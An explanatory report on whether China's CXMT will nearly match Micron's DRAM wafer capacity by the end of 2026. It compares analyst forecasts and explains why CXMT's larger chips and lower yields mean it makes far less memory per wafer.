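# CXMT and Micron: the forecast that China's largest DRAM maker will nearly match Micron's capacity

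## DRAM chips, their makers, and how factory capacity is counted

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers, phones and servers. In July 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research forecast that CXMT would finish the year able to begin processing about 350,000 silicon wafers a month, 25,000 fewer than the American firm Micron. Citrini also forecast that China would later become the world's second-largest DRAM-producing country, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*.

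The forecast came out during a memory shortage. AI data centres were using so much DRAM that supply tightened across the industry and prices rose sharply, according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the contract price of a common 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Any large new source of supply was news, especially because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had long held more than 90 percent of the market between them, according to *保荐人出具的上市保荐书* (2025), the sponsor's recommendation in CXMT's stock-market filing.

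### The memory cell, the wafer and the yield

DRAM stands for dynamic random-access memory. A chip holds billions of identical cells, each storing one bit. A cell has a capacitor, which holds a small electric charge or none, and a transistor, which connects the capacitor to the rest of the chip or cuts it off. To read a cell, the chip raises the voltage on a wire called the wordline. This turns on the transistors along one row, and the charge in each capacitor flows onto a second wire, the bitline, where a sensing circuit registers a one or a zero. Reading drains the capacitor, so the chip has to write the value back. Charge also leaks away on its own, so the chip restores every row many times a second. The memory is called "dynamic" because it needs this constant refreshing, and it loses its data when the power goes off because the refreshing stops.

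Makers compete largely on how small they can build this cell. Engineers express its area in multiples of F², where F is the smallest feature they can print. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explain that sinking the wordline into a trench below the surface shrinks the cell from 8F² to 6F², a quarter less area with the same printing technique. CXMT and all three leaders now build cells this way, with the capacitor stacked above the transistor. Most further shrinkage has to come from reducing F. Because the cell's area is proportional to F², a 10 percent reduction in F shrinks it by 19 percent.

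Each such step is a process generation. The industry labels its recent ones 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. These labels are not exact measurements. CXMT uses its own names. Wang and colleagues treat its G4 as equivalent to 1z and its G5 as equivalent to 1a, and they expect G4 to account for most of the company's output in 2026.

Factories, or fabs, build the chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon 300 millimetres (12 inches) across. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps of printing, etching and coating before the maker tests it and cuts it into chips. It has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for roughly 1,100 chips of 60 square millimetres each, allowing for the space lost around the rim. If the maker shrinks the memory cells, the same wafer holds more chips, or chips with more memory, while the cost of processing it rises much less.

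Yield is the share of chips that work. Wang and colleagues give 85 to 90 percent as the industry standard for a mature 1z process. A fab with a 50 percent yield uses as many wafers and as much machine time as one with a 90 percent yield, but has little more than half as many working chips to sell.

### Commodity DRAM and high-bandwidth memory

Most DRAM is a commodity, so a buyer can usually replace one maker's chip with another's. PCs and servers use a standard type called DDR, and phones use a low-power version called LPDDR. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made from the same kind of wafer, is a stack of DRAM chips placed next to an AI processor to feed it data quickly. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times the wafer area of a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to The Investor's *Chinese chipmaker directs $4.4 billion toward conventional memory*, so a firm that moves production lines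 to HBM ships fewer bits from the same number of wafers. CXMT has barely begun to move to HBM, and DDR and LPDDR brought in roughly 99 percent of its 2025 revenue.

### The Big Three and CXMT

South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix and America's Micron had 37.8, 28.7 and 20.6 percent of world DRAM revenue, respectively, in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). SK hynix leads in HBM, with half of that market's revenue in the second quarter, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), which does not list CXMT in its HBM table. CXMT was founded in 2016, is based in the eastern Chinese city of Hefei, and joined Shanghai's Star Market in July 2026. It runs three fabs, two near Hefei and one in Beijing. Unofficial reports put the capacity of each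 at about 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT targets 30 percent DRAM memory market share by 2030*. The research firm Omdia ranks CXMT fourth in the world by capacity, shipments and sales, as 王 (2026) reported in *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储*. CXMT's share of revenue rose from 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 10 percent a year later, then fell to 9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*.

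### Four ways to measure a DRAM maker

The Citrini forecast is about wafer capacity, the number of wafers a company's installed equipment could start processing in a month. Capacity is measured in wafer starts per month (WSPM), the chip industry's standard unit. SEMI (2022), the trade body for chip-equipment and materials suppliers, used it to project a capacity of 9.2 million wafers a month for the world's 300-millimetre fabs in 2025. Analysts often use capacity partly because they can estimate it from outside a company by tracking factory construction and machine deliveries.

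A factory can process fewer wafers than its capacity allows. The share of capacity in use is called utilisation, and it depends on demand. IC Insights' *Wafer Capacity Forecast to Climb 8.7% As 10 New Fabs Enter Production* (2022) reports that wafer starts across the whole chip industry fell by 4.7 percent in 2019 and grew by 19.0 percent in 2021, while installed capacity changed less. It put utilisation for 2022 at 93 percent. Wang and colleagues assume utilisation in the high nineties for 2026, because DRAM makers keep their machines running in a shortage. At that level, capacity is a fair estimate of the wafers processed this year, though it would be a poor one in a slump.

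Bit shipments measure the memory that customers receive. Leaving aside changes in stock, the sum is:

bits shipped = wafers processed × chips per wafer × yield × bits per chip

Revenue is bits shipped multiplied by the average price per bit. Process generation and yield start to matter at the third measure, and product mix affects both bits and price, so ranking DRAM makers by wafers can give quite a different order from ranking them by revenue.

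Alder and Birch are two invented firms. Alder has the bigger fab but an older process, which fits 1,000 chips on a wafer, of which 75 percent work. Birch has a smaller fab and a newer process, which fits 1,250 chips on a wafer, of which 90 percent work. Every chip holds 16 gigabits. Alder gets $1.00 a gigabit, and Birch, which sells more to data centres, gets $1.10. The last column shows the figures if Birch moves half its wafers to HBM, which yields a third as many bits per wafer and sells for twice Birch's ordinary price per gigabit.

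| In one month | Alder | Birch | Birch, half on HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer capacity | 100,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Wafers processed | 90,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Bits shipped (billion gigabits) | 1.08 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| Revenue | $1.08 billion | $1.58 billion | $1.32 billion |

Alder is the larger company by wafers, whichever way one counts them. Birch is a third larger by bits and nearly half as large again by revenue. Once Birch goes into HBM, Alder passes it in bits and still trails in revenue. (Birch also earns less than it did before the switch. With HBM at only double the ordinary price and three times as hungry for wafers, that is simple arithmetic, and something like it held in 2026, when commodity DRAM carried the better margins.)

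CXMT's actual position in 2025 was similar to Alder's. Wang and colleagues estimate that it had about 13 percent of world DRAM capacity but produced only 9 percent of the bits. They put its DRAM revenue at about $8.6 billion, or about 5 percent of the combined total for CXMT, Samsung ($72.3 billion), SK hynix ($52.1 billion) and Micron ($37.2 billion). By their estimates, CXMT had roughly three-quarters of Micron's wafer capacity at the end of 2025, but less than a quarter of its DRAM revenue for the year.

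Revenue is also an imperfect measure because it depends on prices. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT shipped 11 percent more bits than in the previous quarter, at an average price 57 percent higher. Together, these figures imply revenue growth of about 74 percent, mostly from higher prices. The whole market followed the same pattern. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while bit shipments grew by only about 4 percent in the quarter. In Fortune's *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026), Barbora Valockova, a researcher at Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, described a market "distorted by AI demand, supply shortages and state-backed industrial policy". Shares of revenue are less affected than totals because every maker's prices rose, but they still shift when one product's price rises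 faster than another's. Bits are the best of the four measures for judging how much memory a company adds to the world's supply, although they are harder for outsiders to estimate than wafers.

### Capacity at year end and output during the year

A forecast for "the end of 2026" gives a company's monthly rate in December, which can differ greatly from its average rate over the year if the company is growing quickly. Wang and colleagues forecast that CXMT will go from about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to about 350,000 at the end of 2026. If the increase is steady, CXMT will average 307,500 wafers a month, or about 3.7 million for the year. Multiplying the December rate by twelve gives 4.2 million, which overstates the year's production by about half a million wafers.

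The choice also affects the comparison with Micron, because a year-end figure favours the company that is expanding faster. The same analysts expect Micron to add 30,000 wafers a month of capacity during 2026 and end the year at about 385,000, so its average on the same assumption would be 370,000. CXMT would be 9 percent behind Micron in December and 17 percent behind on average over the year.

CXMT's recent growth is an example. Fan and Li report in *China's CXMT muscles into DRAM's top tier* that the company was processing about 100,000 wafers a month in early 2024 and 200,000 by the first quarter of 2025. Yet Omdia's total for 2024 was 1.62 million wafers, an average of 135,000 a month. Sales come later still, because a wafer spends weeks or months in the fab and its chips then need testing and packaging, so machines that start up in December 2026 will produce memory for customers in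 2027.

### Wafers by the month, the quarter and the year

Analysts count wafers over all three periods, and reports sometimes mix them up. On 17 July 2026, the technology site TechSpot covered the Citrini forecast in an article titled *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers*. The text explains that 40,000 was CXMT's monthly capacity in 2020, while 720,000 was its output for a whole quarter at the end of 2025. The later figure works out to 240,000 wafers a month, so CXMT had grown sixfold, not eighteenfold as the headline suggests.

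A Korean press report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki supports the conversion, citing Omdia for an average of 240,000 wafers a month at CXMT. The uncorrected number, 720,000, is also Citrini's estimate of Samsung's monthly capacity at the end of 2026, so a reader who compared the two would wrongly conclude that CXMT had already caught up with the largest DRAM maker in the world.

TechSpot's article also misstates CXMT's expected capacity as a range of 350,000 to 375,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware gives 350,000 for CXMT and 375,000 for Micron, as does TweakTown's *China's CXMT is on track to nearly match Micron's DRAM production capacity* (2026), which uses monthly units throughout and compares CXMT's 40,000 in 2020 with the 350,000 expected at the end of 2026.

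Annual and monthly figures also can't be compared directly. The report on SemiWiki lists annual totals of 7.6 million wafers for Samsung, 5.97 million for SK hynix and 3.6 million for Micron, apparently for 2025, next to a monthly figure for CXMT. Those totals are about 633,000, 498,000 and 300,000 wafers a month. CXMT's 240,000 a month is close to half of SK hynix's figure and four-fifths of Micron's.

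## The July 2026 forecast and the other estimates of CXMT's capacity

Citrini Research sells investment research by subscription, mostly on which themes and shares it expects to do well. In January 2026 it announced that it had hired two semiconductor analysts, known as Zephyr and Jukan. In *Semis Memo*, Citrini (2026) introduced them as supply-chain specialists and described the firm as having a liking for "strong, occasionally non-consensus views". Zephyr published the DRAM forecast on X on 13 July.

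Most of the public detail about the model comes from Tom's Hardware, which described it two days later. Rißka's *DRAM-Ausbaupläne im Detail*, on the German technology site ComputerBase, had already covered the post, and TweakTown and TechSpot also worked from it. All four outlets are therefore reporting the same estimate when they give the 350,000 figure.

### How the model works

Citrini's model is bottom-up, meaning that it estimates the capacity of each factory, or fab, and adds these up to get a figure for the company. An analyst first estimates how many wafers a month each fab could process if its machines filled the cleanroom, the dust-free hall where they stand. Construction schedules and machine deliveries then suggest how much of that space will be working by a given date.

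A chipmaker can have much more cleanroom space than working machines. JHICC, a smaller Chinese firm in the model, has cleanroom space for 120,000 wafers a month, but Citrini counts none of it for 2026 because the machines for the first 60,000 were not due until around the end of the year.

Citrini expects Samsung to have capacity for 720,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, SK hynix 590,000, Micron 375,000 and CXMT 350,000, or about 2 million in total. Rißka points out that these are theoretical maximums, which don't account for yield or for how the makers divide their wafers between products. He also notes that CXMT makes only DRAM, while Micron also makes other kinds of memory. At the time of the forecast, Micron's latest quarterly profit was $26 billion, and CXMT's was at most $4.8 billion.

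### Five estimates

SemiAnalysis, which sells a newsletter and a detailed model of the memory industry, published the forecast by Wang and colleagues on 23 June. In mid-July, Counterpoint Research (2026), which provides market data and reports for the technology industry, estimated that CXMT's capacity was 320,000 and expected it to reach 420,000 by 2027. In *An analysis of CXMT's prospects ahead of its IPO*, the investment research and ratings firm Morningstar estimated 325,000 for the end of 2026.

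The Japanese bank Nomura began covering CXMT on 27 July, the day CXMT's shares started trading. According to 404kresearch's *CXMT Deep Dive*, a newsletter article about Nomura's report, the bank's main model also puts CXMT's capacity at 350,000 at the end of 2026.

| Estimate (thousands of wafers a month) | Date in 2026 | CXMT, end of 2026 | Micron, end of 2026 | CXMT later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
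| SemiAnalysis (Wang and colleagues) | 23 June | 350 | 385 | 420 at end of 2027, 500 at end of 2028 |
| Citrini (via Tom's Hardware) | 13 July | 350 | 375 | 950 in 2030 |
| Counterpoint Research | 15 July | none given; 320 in July | none given | 420 by 2027 |
| Morningstar | July, before the listing | 325 | none given | none given |
| Nomura (via 404kresearch) | 27 July | 350 | none given | 450 at end of 2027, 550 at end of 2028 |

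Counterpoint's numbers are consistent with the other estimates if "by 2027" means by the end of that year. Linear growth from 320,000 wafers in mid-July 2026 to 420,000 in December 2027 would put capacity at about 350,000 at the end of 2026. If "by 2027" means by the start of the year, CXMT would be well ahead of Micron, but it would have to add 100,000 wafers of capacity in under six months. SemiAnalysis also estimates 420,000 for the end of 2027, so the first reading is much more likely.

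The SemiAnalysis and Citrini estimates in the table may not be independent. They are identical for CXMT and Samsung, and differ by 5,000 wafers for SK hynix and 10,000 for Micron. Two analysts working separately could get results this close, since they would be tracking the same building sites and many of the same machine deliveries. Citrini could also have drawn on SemiAnalysis's figures, which had been out for three weeks. The published accounts don't show whether it did, so the two estimates together are probably stronger evidence than a single estimate but weaker than two independent ones.

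Nomura's estimate looks more independent because it reaches 350,000 from different figures. Nomura estimates that CXMT started from 280,000 at the end of 2025 and would add 70,000 during 2026, while SemiAnalysis estimates a start of 265,000 and an addition of 85,000. Nomura's report is inconsistent, though, because its appendix gives CXMT's target for the end of 2026 as 300,000. 404kresearch treats 350,000 as the bank's own estimate, since CXMT has not announced a plan to reach it.

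Morningstar's model also implies a higher combined capacity for Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, roughly 1.95 million wafers a month, because it puts CXMT's 325,000 at about one-sixth of their total. Citrini's figures for the three companies add up to 1.685 million and SemiAnalysis's to 1.7 million. Morningstar must either estimate their capacity at about 250,000 wafers a month more or count capacity differently. If some of the extra capacity is Micron's, CXMT is further behind Micron than the headline comparison suggests.

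The firms disagree far more about CXMT's value than about its capacity. Morningstar valued the shares at 14.90 yuan and Nomura set a target of 116 yuan, nearly eight times as much, though their capacity estimates were only 8 percent apart. An investor can estimate CXMT's wafer capacity about right and still badly misjudge the company, so disagreement about the share price is a poor guide to how uncertain the capacity is.

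### What CXMT has disclosed

CXMT's official documents do not state its total monthly capacity, according to 404kresearch, but they do give its utilisation, which was 95.73 percent in 2025. TechSpot put CXMT's output at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 240,000 wafers a month. At that utilisation, its capacity would be about 251,000, compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 265,000 and Nomura's of 280,000 for the same date. The 251,000 figure is approximate because the utilisation rate is an average for the whole year. Even for a past date, the three estimates span nearly 30,000 wafers a month, more than the 25,000 that separates CXMT from Micron in Citrini's forecast.

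The forecast therefore cannot reliably rank companies whose capacities are close, but it does support the looser claim that CXMT is approaching Micron's size in wafers. The two firms that estimate Micron's capacity both put it ahead of CXMT at the end of 2026, one by 25,000 wafers a month and the other by 35,000. The gap grows to 60,000 if Morningstar's estimate for CXMT is compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate for Micron, although the two firms may not be counting the same things.

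Since its listing, CXMT has described its expansion in general terms. *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26* (Li, 2026) reports that the company was expanding capacity and upgrading its processes in September. Third-quarter revenue was 118.71 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), up 19 percent from the second quarter, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). At a briefing on 17 November, chief executive Cao Kanyu attributed the growth to higher production capacity, a faster ramp-up at the company's fabs and stronger prices.

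Cao's remarks are consistent with CXMT still adding wafer capacity, but the 19 percent is revenue growth, which can't be converted into a wafer count without knowing how much of it came from prices. Cao also spoke of three fabs. To reach 350,000 wafers a month, three fabs would have to average about 117,000 each, compared with roughly 100,000 in unofficial reports. Either the existing fabs have more capacity than reported, a new building has to start production before the end of the year, or the 350,000 figure is somewhat high.

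### The gap with Micron through 2028

Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also expect CXMT to add 85,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2026, 70,000 in 2027 and 80,000 in 2028. They expect Micron to add 30,000, 90,000 and 115,000 in the same years. The table below estimates each company's capacity, in thousands of wafers a month, by starting from their figures for the end of 2026, subtracting that year's additions to get the earlier figure and adding later additions to get the rest. The last column compares CXMT's additions with those of all four large makers, using the same analysts' forecasts for Samsung (15, 50 and 110) and SK hynix (60, 60 and 90).

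| End of year | CXMT | Micron | Gap | CXMT as a percentage of Micron | CXMT's share of the four makers' additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265 | 355 | 90 | 75% | |
| 2026 | 350 | 385 | 35 | 91% | 45% |
| 2027 | 420 | 475 | 55 | 88% | 26% |
| 2028 | 500 | 590 | 90 | 85% | 20% |

On these numbers, the gap between CXMT and Micron shrinks by more than half during 2026, is narrowest at the end of that year, and returns to its end-2025 size by the end of 2028. It widens again mainly because Micron expands faster. CXMT keeps adding capacity for 70,000 to 80,000 wafers a month each year, while Micron goes from adding about a third as much as CXMT in 2026 to adding nearly one and a half times as much afterward. As a share of Micron's capacity, CXMT keeps part of its gain, ending 2028 at 85 percent, compared with 75 percent at the end of 2025.

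As the last column shows, CXMT accounts for almost half of the four companies' new wafer capacity in 2026, mostly because the other three are adding so little. By 2028 its share falls to a fifth. The large share in 2026 helps explain why the Citrini forecast appeared when it did.

Nomura's forecast would make the near-parity last longer. Nomura expects CXMT to add 100,000 wafers a month of capacity in both 2027 and 2028, reaching 550,000. Compared with SemiAnalysis's figures for Micron, that leaves gaps of 25,000 at the end of 2027 and 40,000 at the end of 2028, close to the 2026 gap. However, Nomura's forecast depends heavily on new fabs in Shanghai. The bank's sanctions scenario delays two phases there with a combined capacity of 200,000 wafers a month. Subtracting that from 550,000 leaves CXMT at 350,000 in 2028, the same as Nomura's forecast for the end of 2026.

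A delay at Micron would narrow the gap. If Micron added only half of the 90,000 wafers of capacity that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027, it would end that year at 430,000, 10,000 more than CXMT. How long the two companies stay nearly level therefore depends at least as much on how fast Micron builds as on how fast CXMT does.

### Micron's expansion

Micron's expansion started slowly, and SemiAnalysis expects it to add little capacity in 2026. This agrees with Borecraft's blog post *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*, which reports that the three leading DRAM makers were spending on HBM equipment and newer processes in 2026 instead of new wafer capacity. The post dates Micron's first new fab in Idaho to 2027 at the earliest.

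Micron has also completed its purchase of a fab from the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC, has begun to equip it and plans a second one on the site, according to ComputerBase. Because the building already exists, the PSMC fab is one of the more likely sources of new wafers in 2027. TrendForce reports that Micron is also expanding in Hiroshima, Japan, where it makes DRAM on its 1b process and first introduced EUV lithography.

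In May 2026 Micron said that it would quadruple its output of DDR4 wafers, an older type of memory, at its fab in Manassas, Virginia. TrendForce expects the total number of wafers entering that fab each month to be only 1.5 times as high in late 2027 as in the second quarter of 2026. Much of the fourfold increase comes from Micron moving production around within the company. An analyst who multiplied the whole fab's capacity by four would therefore badly overstate it, and anyone estimating CXMT's capacity from announcements in China could make the same mistake.

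The strongest evidence that Micron will speed up its expansion came after the June and July forecasts. On 30 September its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the company was "increasing our investments in technology, products and manufacturing", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron CEO bets fiscal 2027 tops a record 2026, raises capital spending* (2026). Micron expects to invest about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year, which began in September, and more in the second half, as 鲍 (2026) reported in *美光电话会*, an account of the earnings call for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. By comparison, the Borecraft post cites a TrendForce estimate of about $13.5 billion for Micron in all of 2026. The two figures may not cover the same spending, but they clearly show that Micron's investment is rising.

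Most of the increase will go toward building fabs, because Micron wants more capacity from 2028 onward and new sites take a very long time to prepare. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis's forecast that the largest addition will come in 2028. It gives much less support to the 90,000 wafers forecast for 2027, which have to come from buildings that already exist or are nearly finished.

Micron also has less reason than usual to abandon its plans halfway. DRAM makers have often cut investment when prices fell, but by September customers had committed to buy more than 75 percent of Micron's 2027 output. Some had signed contracts running to 2031 that require them to pay even if they don't take the memory. Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, said the contracts gave the company a clearer view of future demand, and cited this as a reason for building early.

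### The 950,000 wafers forecast for 2030

Citrini expects CXMT to have capacity for 950,000 wafers a month in 2030, with 400,000 on the 1a process generation, 400,000 on 1b and 150,000 on 1c. None of that capacity would use G4, CXMT's main process in 2026, and more than half would use processes newer than G5, its most advanced now. Tom's Hardware reports that Citrini considers China harder to forecast than the established makers, mainly because the supply of lithography machines is uncertain.

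To go from 350,000 at the end of 2026 to 950,000 at the end of 2030, CXMT would have to add 600,000 in four years, or 150,000 a year. SemiAnalysis forecasts that it will add at most 85,000 in any year between 2026 and 2028. If CXMT reached SemiAnalysis's estimate of 500,000 at the end of 2028, it would have to add 225,000 a year in 2029 and 2030. If it reached Nomura's estimate of 550,000, it would have to add 200,000 a year.

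The number of wafers added each year is a better test of Citrini's forecast than the percentage growth rate, because each additional 10,000 wafers a month needs roughly the same floor space and number of machines, however big the company already is. Citrini expects CXMT to add wafers nearly twice as fast as in 2026, for four years in a row. The forecast looks less extreme as a growth rate, at about 28 percent a year compared with the 32 percent that SemiAnalysis expects in 2026 alone, but a company that starts small can grow by a high percentage while adding relatively few wafers. CXMT does have an advantage in construction speed. Citrini estimates that it builds cleanrooms in about 12 months, while the rest of the industry takes 21 to 24.

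The known building plans also fall short of 950,000. CXMT is building fabs near Shanghai and Hefei and considering another in Beijing, and Reuters calculates that together these could raise its capacity above 600,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (2026). Wang and colleagues think the Shanghai site alone could eventually hold more than 400,000. Adding 400,000 to CXMT's 350,000 for the end of 2026 gives 750,000, and the remaining 200,000 would have to come from further growth in Hefei and Beijing or from sites not yet announced. The same analysts see little chance of CXMT speeding up its building, because fabs take a long time to construct.

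Counterpoint reports that CXMT aims to double its capacity by 2030 and triple it by 2035. From the July 2026 level of 320,000, that would be about 640,000 in 2030, close to the Reuters total, and 960,000 in 2035. Citrini's forecast therefore has CXMT reaching in 2030 roughly the size that Counterpoint says the company hopes to reach in 2035. Hwang, a Counterpoint research director, discusses CXMT's part in a "more aggressive supply outlook" in a later report, *memory solutions for gen ai part 38 supply bombs demand doubts*, but moving the 2035 figure forward to 2030 would still be a very large revision.

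Citrini's 2030 figures for other companies also run high. It puts SK hynix at 1.18 million wafers a month, exactly twice its estimate for the end of 2026. Citrini seems to have taken SK hynix's public promise to double its capacity at face value. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity to 1M Monthly Wafers* (2026) relays a Korean report that the company has told suppliers to expect about 1 million, in 2030 or 2031. For Samsung, Citrini gives 1.14 to 1.45 million, a range almost as wide as CXMT's entire capacity in 2026. Citrini seems to assume that memory makers will build what they say they will, on time. If so, its forecast of 950,000 for CXMT reflects optimism about the whole industry more than a special view of CXMT.

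The published accounts of the model give no 2030 figure for Micron, but a rough one can be worked out from the totals. Rißka puts capacity at the end of 2030 at 4.8 million wafers a month. If that covers only the four large companies, as he implies, subtracting the other three leaves Micron with between 1.2 and 1.5 million, at least three times its 2026 capacity. That is hard to believe when SK hynix is forecast only to double. If the total also includes the 460,000 wafers that Citrini expects from smaller Chinese makers, between 760,000 and 1.07 million remain for Micron and everyone else. CXMT's 950,000 falls inside that range, so it is not possible to tell from Citrini's figures which of the two companies would be larger in 2030.

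## Why the same number of wafers yields less memory at CXMT

If CXMT and Micron end 2026 with nearly the same wafer capacity, Micron will probably still make about twice as much memory. Most of the difference comes from how many chips each company fits on a wafer, and some of it from yield, the share of those chips that work. A fab's monthly output in bits is the number of wafers it processes multiplied by chips per wafer, bits per chip and yield.

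Makers publish the number of bits on a chip. The number of chips on a wafer follows from the chip's area, which a laboratory can measure by buying a memory module and opening it. Yields are trade secrets, so outsiders have to assume them.

### Chips per wafer

The research firm TechInsights takes chips apart and measures them. It found sixteen CXMT chips made on the G4 process in a pair of PC memory modules from the Chinese brand Gloway, according to a TechInsights text reposted on SemiWiki. Each chip holds 16 gigabits in 66.99 square millimetres, a density of 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre.

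A common estimate of the number of whole chips, allowing for the waste around the rim, is:

chips per wafer ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter (300 millimetres) and A is the chip's area. Dividing the wafer's area by the area of CXMT's chip gives 1,055, and subtracting about 80 incomplete chips at the edge leaves roughly 970 complete chips.

The best public measurement for Micron is of a 16-gigabit chip made on its 1b process, which Micron writes as 1β. TechInsights took the chip from an iPhone 15 Pro and measured it at 36.78 square millimetres, little more than half the size of CXMT's. The table takes the chip areas for all four companies from *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* (Choe, 2025), a TechInsights slide deck.

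| 16-gigabit chip | Process | Area (mm²) | Gigabits per mm² | Chips per wafer | Gigabits per wafer, before yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT, DDR5 | G4 | 66.99 | 0.239 | 970 | 15,500 |
| Micron, LPDDR5 | 1b | 36.78 | 0.435 | 1,810 | 29,000 |
| Samsung, LPDDR5X | 1b | 36.68 | 0.436 | 1,820 | 29,100 |
| SK hynix, DDR5 | 1b | 37.98 | 0.421 | 1,750 | 28,000 |

(The slides show slightly higher densities for Samsung and SK hynix because they count 1,024 megabits to the gigabit for those two companies and 1,000 for Micron. The table uses 1,000 throughout.)

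The type of memory explains little of the gap. Micron's chip is for phones and CXMT's is for PCs, but SK hynix's PC chip is almost as small as Micron's. The areas leave out the narrow lanes where the saw cuts the wafer. TechInsights' *Micron D1β LPDDR5X DRAM Transistor Characterization Report* gives 37.47 square millimetres for Micron's whole chip, and using that figure would lower Micron's count by about 2 percent.

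CXMT's memory cells are larger than Micron's, at 0.0020 square micrometres against 0.00133, but this explains less than half of the difference in chip size. The roughly 17.2 billion cells in a 16-gigabit chip cover about 34 square millimetres at CXMT and 23 at Micron. The remaining circuits, which find, read and transmit the data, take up about 33 square millimetres at CXMT and 14 at Micron. CXMT could therefore save a good deal of space by redesigning these circuits, without printing smaller cells.

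CXMT's G4 DDR5 chip is almost exactly as dense as Micron's first DDR5 chip, which was made on the equivalent 1z process and stored 0.241 gigabits per square millimetre, according to TechInsights. But the Big Three began mass-producing 16-gigabit DDR5 chips in 2021, and TechInsights put CXMT about three years behind them.

Micron says its newer 1c process, which it calls 1γ, gives over 30 percent more bits per wafer than 1b for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip. That would be about 37,700 gigabits per wafer, nearly two and a half times as many as on a G4 wafer. TechInsights' *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM* describes an analysis of one of these chips, taken from a server module, but TechInsights gives the dimensions only to its customers.

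### Adding the yield

Wang and colleagues suspect that G4's yield is below the 85 to 90 percent standard for a mature 1z process. They infer this from CXMT's low profit margins in 2024 and 2025, though low prices and the cost of starting up new fabs also reduce margins. The calculation below assumes yields of 80 percent for CXMT and 90 percent for Micron, and uses Citrini's capacities for the end of 2026.

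| | CXMT, all on G4 | Micron, all on 1b |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 350,000 | 375,000 |
| Chips per wafer | 970 | 1,810 |
| Assumed yield | 80% | 90% |
| Working chips per wafer | 776 | 1,629 |
| Gigabits per wafer | 12,400 | 26,100 |
| Gigabits per month | 4.3 billion | 9.8 billion |

CXMT would make 44 percent as much memory as Micron from 93 percent as many wafers. This result does not depend much on the yields. If CXMT's yield also reached 90 percent, it would still make only half as much memory as Micron, because its chips would stay the same size. At a 70 percent yield, it would make 39 percent as much.

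However, the table overstates Micron's output because Micron uses some of its wafers for HBM and some for older products such as DDR4, both of which yield fewer bits per wafer than ordinary memory on 1b. Wafers on 1c yield more bits than those on 1b. Market data can show how much these differences matter.

### Checking the calculation against market shares

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's share of world DRAM capacity to rise from about 13 percent in 2025 to 17 percent in 2027, and its share of bits to rise from 9 to 12 percent. In both years, a CXMT wafer would yield about 70 percent as much memory as the world average. That average includes CXMT's own wafers, which lower it, so a CXMT wafer would yield about two-thirds as much as the average wafer from other makers.

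Two-thirds is higher than the half that the chip measurements suggest, and HBM probably explains much of the difference. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so it lowers the average number of bits per wafer at SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make a lot of it. CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025.

If the other makers use 20 percent of their wafers for HBM and get a third of the usual bits from them, their average wafer yields 13 percent fewer bits than their ordinary wafers. CXMT gets two-thirds of that average, which is only 57 percent of what an ordinary wafer yields. The assumed 20 percent is plausible. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have 100,000 HBM wafers a month in 2028, or 12 percent of the world's supply. That implies about 830,000 a month worldwide, more than a quarter of the DRAM capacity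 they expect that year.

CXMT's bit share therefore depends partly on its competitors' choices. If they moved wafers from HBM back to ordinary memory, CXMT's share would fall even with no change in its own fabs. CXMT also gives up bits as it moves into HBM. Wang and colleagues expect it to use nearly 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026. These would hold no more memory than 10,000 ordinary wafers, and less after stacking losses.

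SemiAnalysis's capacity shares are inconsistent. In one passage, Wang and colleagues give CXMT 13 percent of world capacity in 2025. In another, they give it 11 percent of world "supply" that year, rising to 17 percent in 2028. If CXMT had 11 percent of the wafers and 9 percent of the bits, its wafers would yield 0.82 times as many bits each as the world average.

The wafer counts imply that CXMT had 14 percent of the four largest makers' combined capacity at the end of 2025. Including the smaller makers would lower this slightly, so 13 percent fits better than 11 percent. The 11 percent figure may be an average over the year, when CXMT was growing quickly. The repeated 17 percent figure is less of a problem, because CXMT's competitors also expand in 2028.

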